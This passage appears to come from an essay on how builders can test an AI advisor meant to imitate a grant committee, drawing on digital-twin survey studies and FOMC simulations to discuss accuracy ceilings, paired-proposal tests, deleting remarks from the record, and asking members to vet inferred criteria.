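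Suppose the invented committee reaches the same decision on 80 per cent of repeated proposals. The best possible advisor might still score more than 80 per cent. Suppose that there is one decision the committee would usually make on each proposal, and that it departs from this with probability *e* each time. Two rounds then agree with probability

(1 − *e*)² + *e*²

This equals 0.8 when *e* is about 0.11, so an advisor that always predicted the usual decision would be right 89 per cent of the time. But the inconsistency may be concentrated in close cases. If the committee always decides 60 per cent of proposals the same way and effectively tosses a coin over the rest, its two rounds also agree 80 per cent of the time, but no advisor's expected accuracy can exceed 80 per cent. The highest accuracy the builders could expect is therefore between 80 and 89 per cent, depending on how the inconsistency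 is spread across proposals.

### How well models predict individual people

Researchers have run much larger versions of this test on members of the public. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and views for about two hours each. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. A language model then read each person's material and predicted their answers to 150 questions. The researchers removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.

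They have since revised the study using Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, with the following results.

| How the answer was predicted | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks apart | 79.5% |

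Predictions based on the interview closed half the gap in accuracy between giving everyone the most common answer and matching how consistently people repeat their own answers. Adding people's other survey answers raised this to two-thirds. This is good evidence that views people haven't directly stated can be inferred from what they say. The interviews contained the answer to only about one question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten.

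An early version of the study became known for an accuracy of 85 per cent, and *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) quotes that figure. It is the model's accuracy divided by the consistency of people's own answers. In the revised study, predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75 per cent on that measure.

#### Digital twins

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that answers as a particular person after reading data about them. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) provided the data for more than 2,000 twins by collecting people's answers to over 500 questions. In the first tests, the twins matched people's answers 72 per cent of the time, which was 88 per cent of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers.

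Peng and colleagues then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, covering subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. They compared 164 kinds of response with those of the twins. For most of these, they measured accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − (average gap between person and twin) / (range of possible answers)

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, barely more than versions given only demographic facts or no personal information. Even random answers scored 0.629.

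The twins did somewhat better at showing how people differed from one another. For each kind of response, the researchers calculated the correlation between people's answers and those of their twins. It averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the versions with only demographic facts and 0.08 for those with no personal information. All these correlations are weak, and they can't be compared with the higher ones from the interview study because Park and colleagues calculated those across questions for each person. A twin can score well on that measure by giving generally popular answers, without capturing what makes its person unusual.

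*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that on personality questionnaires, models often stayed close to what people in general would answer, so a low average error did not prove that they had captured an individual. The study therefore looked separately at people with unusually high or low scores. The builders of the invented committee's advisor should likewise check its predictions for the member who most often disagrees with her colleagues.

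It isn't clear why the interview study found a much larger benefit from personal data than Peng and colleagues did. The newer model may have helped. Another possible reason is that the new questions in the twin studies were often quite unlike the old ones, whereas the interview study used survey questions about attitudes, which the interviews and other survey answers covered well. If the difference in questions is the explanation, an advisor will predict decisions on familiar kinds of proposal better than on new ones.

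#### Simulations of the FOMC

Researchers can test an advisor on professionals whose decisions have consequences by simulating the FOMC, which sets US interest rates. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4o mini play a few of the participants at the eight meetings of 2018. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o play three typical kinds of member at 16 meetings.

Two later projects simulated more of the real members. *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (Helm and Dassori, 2026) gave GPT-4o mini a short biography and a searchable collection of statements for each of 17 members. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) had GPT-4o play the voting members at 218 meetings, using their biographies and the economic data available at the time.

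| Simulation | Meetings | Correct predictions | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seok and colleagues | 2018 | 75% | 50%, always no change |
| Hou and colleagues | 2023 to 2024 | 94% | 56%, always no change |
| Helm and Dassori | 2022 to 2025 | 69% | 47%, base rate |
| Kazinnik and Sinclair | 2000 to June 2026 | 91% | 66%, always no change |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the first two count a prediction as correct only if the size of the change is right, while the last counts only whether the committee raised, cut or held the rate. The 94 per cent comes from 15 correct predictions out of 16, which gives a confidence interval of about 72 to 99 per cent. The system's agents were given the financial markets' estimates of the chance of a rise or cut, so the best baseline would be the outcome the markets considered most likely, but Hou and colleagues mainly compare the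 system with other forecasting methods.

The largest study includes a more careful check for answers the model might already know. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked GPT-4o to recall past decisions without any economic data, it gave the correct change for 97 per cent of the meetings. Yet the simulation's average error was only slightly larger for the 22 meetings after the model's training data ends (0.091 percentage points) than for earlier meetings (0.082). Nine of the simulation's ten largest errors were also for meetings whose outcomes the model could recall. This suggests that most of the simulation's success did not come from memory.

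But the simulation received the real interest rate and the committee's latest statement before every meeting. Holm-Hadulla (2026) of the European Central Bank notes in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, slides on an earlier draft, that accuracy was "much lower" in an unconditional test. An advisor's builders have to decide which situation matters to them. A grant advisor will normally know the committee's latest decisions, so the easier test may be the relevant one.

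These scores also measure how well a model predicts the committee's decision, which it can do without understanding each member. Kazinnik and Sinclair found that using a voting formula to combine the simulated members' initial opinions worked about as well as having them discuss the decision. In the 2018 simulation, the committee's result was right in six of eight meetings, but the rate at which each simulated member agreed with their real counterpart ranged from 37.5 to 87.5 per cent, excluding a chair who attended only once.

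Sounding like a member isn't enough either. Helm and Dassori trained a program to identify which of the 17 simulated members had written an answer. It was right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent by chance. Another program could tell simulated statements from real ones only slightly better than it could tell apart two sets of real statements. But when the researchers used the simulations to rank members by how much they favoured higher interest rates, the ranking was no better than one made by averaging each member's recorded statements.

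#### From survey answers to professional decisions

A grant decision involves a long document, limited money and colleagues who may object, whereas a survey answer takes a few seconds and commits nobody to anything. Park and colleagues came closest to such a decision with five games in which participants could win or lose real money, for example by deciding how much to share with someone else. The interviews did not improve predictions of what people did in these games. Predictions using the interview and survey answers had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21.

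The FOMC studies show that models can predict real professional decisions, but the FOMC publishes an unusual amount about its reasoning, and most of the economic data behind its decisions are public. Neither is true of a grant committee. For people building an advisor for one, the survey results will probably be more useful for designing a test than for predicting the advisor's score.

### Changing one feature at a time

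Builders can find out which criterion an advisor is using by giving it two versions of a proposal that differ in only one feature. Suppose the invented committee's advisor gives a one-person instrument project four marks out of ten, and seven when the applicant has a trained deputy. If the members' own marks also rise by about three between the same two versions, the advisor has probably learned both the criterion and its approximate weight.

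The size of the difference matters because language models can exaggerate it. Park and colleagues ran simulated participants through five psychology experiments that real participants had also completed. The median effect was 8.2 times as large as in the real participants when the simulations were given only demographic details, and 4.9 times as large when they were given interviews and survey answers. The simulations still ranked the five effects in roughly the right order. Similarly, an advisor could correctly learn that the committee cares about deputies but exaggerate how much, taking off eight marks when there isn't one.

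In one experiment, a change made no detectable difference to the real participants, but some of the simulations reacted to it. The builders should therefore also test changes that ought to make no difference, such as giving the applicant a different surname or swapping the order of two sections. They should run each version several times, because a language model may give different marks to the same proposal.

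Comparisons with members can also mislead, because a member who reads both versions side by side will notice that only the staffing differs and may give it more weight than she would in a meeting. It is better to have some members mark one version and the rest mark the other, mixed in with ordinary proposals, and to swap the groups for the next pair. With five members, the builders will need several pairs before differences between the members average out.

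Adding a deputy may also change more than one thing, since it could suggest a better-run laboratory or a more expensive project. The builders can state the budget in both versions, but they can't control everything a reader infers. The test also can't reveal a criterion that nobody has thought to vary.

### Removing a statement from the record

An advisor that follows the members' words too closely will probably change its advice sharply when a single remark is removed. The builders can test for this by deleting "We need more novel work" from the invented committee's recordings, running the advisor again and comparing the new marks with the old ones. The remark is weak evidence of a standing preference, so removing it should make only a small difference. If a highly original project falls from first place to eighth, the advisor was relying too heavily on the remark.

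The same method works in reverse. Kazinnik and Sinclair told their simulated FOMC that the President was publicly demanding an interest rate one percentage point lower. The message contained no new economic information, yet the committee's rate moved about a tenth of the way towards the demand, and by a similar amount when the President demanded a higher rate. The simulation alone can't show whether this is too much, because that depends on how the real members would respond.

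A remark may also have a large effect because it should have one. If a member says that the foundation's rules forbid permanent posts, removing the remark should change the advice on any proposal that asks for one. Before running the test, the builders therefore need to write down how much each remark should matter. Otherwise they may find a justification for whatever the advisor does.

A small change does not always show that the advisor gives a criterion the right weight. An advisor could give novelty far too much weight and still hardly react to the loss of one remark, because the committee mentions novelty in 30 of its 40 discussions. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 per cent of each interview, the model's predictive accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. The builders should also try removing every remark about a criterion at once.

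The builders also need to know how much the marks change when nothing relevant has been deleted. For each remark they delete, they can separately delete an irrelevant one of similar length and compare the two effects over, say, ten runs. If the advisor retrieves passages from the record, a deletion may bring another passage into the prompt, so the builders should check what replaced the deleted remark. If the advisor is a fine-tuned model, they would need to retrain it without the remark.

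### Asking members to accept or reject the criteria

The builders can also show members the criteria the advisor has inferred and ask whether those criteria are right. Members can spot a misunderstanding that no score would reveal, such as recording "dislikes small teams" when they only want someone who can take over. Before the advisor uses a criterion, members must also agree that it should guide decisions.

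But people accept plausible descriptions too easily, as the choice-blindness experiments suggest. The builders can measure this tendency by mixing the inferred criteria with false ones that sound equally reasonable. If a member accepts five of six inferred criteria but also four of six false ones, her approval is weak evidence that the inferred criteria are right. It is much stronger evidence if she accepts the same five and rejects all six false ones.

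A decision-maker who rejects a criterion may mean that she has never used it or that she is ashamed of having used it. The builders should ask her separately whether she has used it in past decisions and whether the advisor should use it in future.

| Her answers about an inferred criterion | What the builders do |
|---|---|
| It has affected my decisions, and it should | Add it, and check its weight with paired proposals |
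| It has affected my decisions, but it shouldn't | Leave it out, and tell the committee about the pattern |
| It hasn't affected my decisions, but it should | Treat it as a new aim for the committee to discuss |
| It hasn't affected my decisions, and it shouldn't | Leave it out, and use paired proposals to see whether she applies it unknowingly |

She should answer in private and only after she has marked the paired proposals.

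### Whether imitation is easier to check than wisdom

Leong favours imitation largely because it is easier for builders to check whether a person would say something than whether it is wise. Discovering that advice is unwise might take a lot of experience and be costly, and people disagree about what wisdom is. A grant committee has a similar difficulty, because it may wait years to see how a project turns out.

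He is right about the comparison, but checking what someone would say is hard. A person's answer to "Would you say this?" is itself a statement, so it may be mistaken or insincere, and it may change by next month. A historical figure's writings may be no better as a test, because they may have been in the language model's original training data. The FOMC study shows how much a model can recall about a well-documented subject.

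An imitation of an invented committee member could also pass Leong's test and still recommend the one-person instrument that she would vote against. Builders of a decision advisor should therefore ask whether she would choose what it recommends, and check the answer against held-out decisions and new proposals.

Even a perfect answer to that question would not show that her choice was wise. Leong's plan addresses this by having the advisor imitate wise people, so someone has to judge who is wise before training begins. A foundation usually makes a similar judgement when it appoints its committee. If it appoints the wrong people, an advisor could pass every test of agreement with them and still give bad advice.
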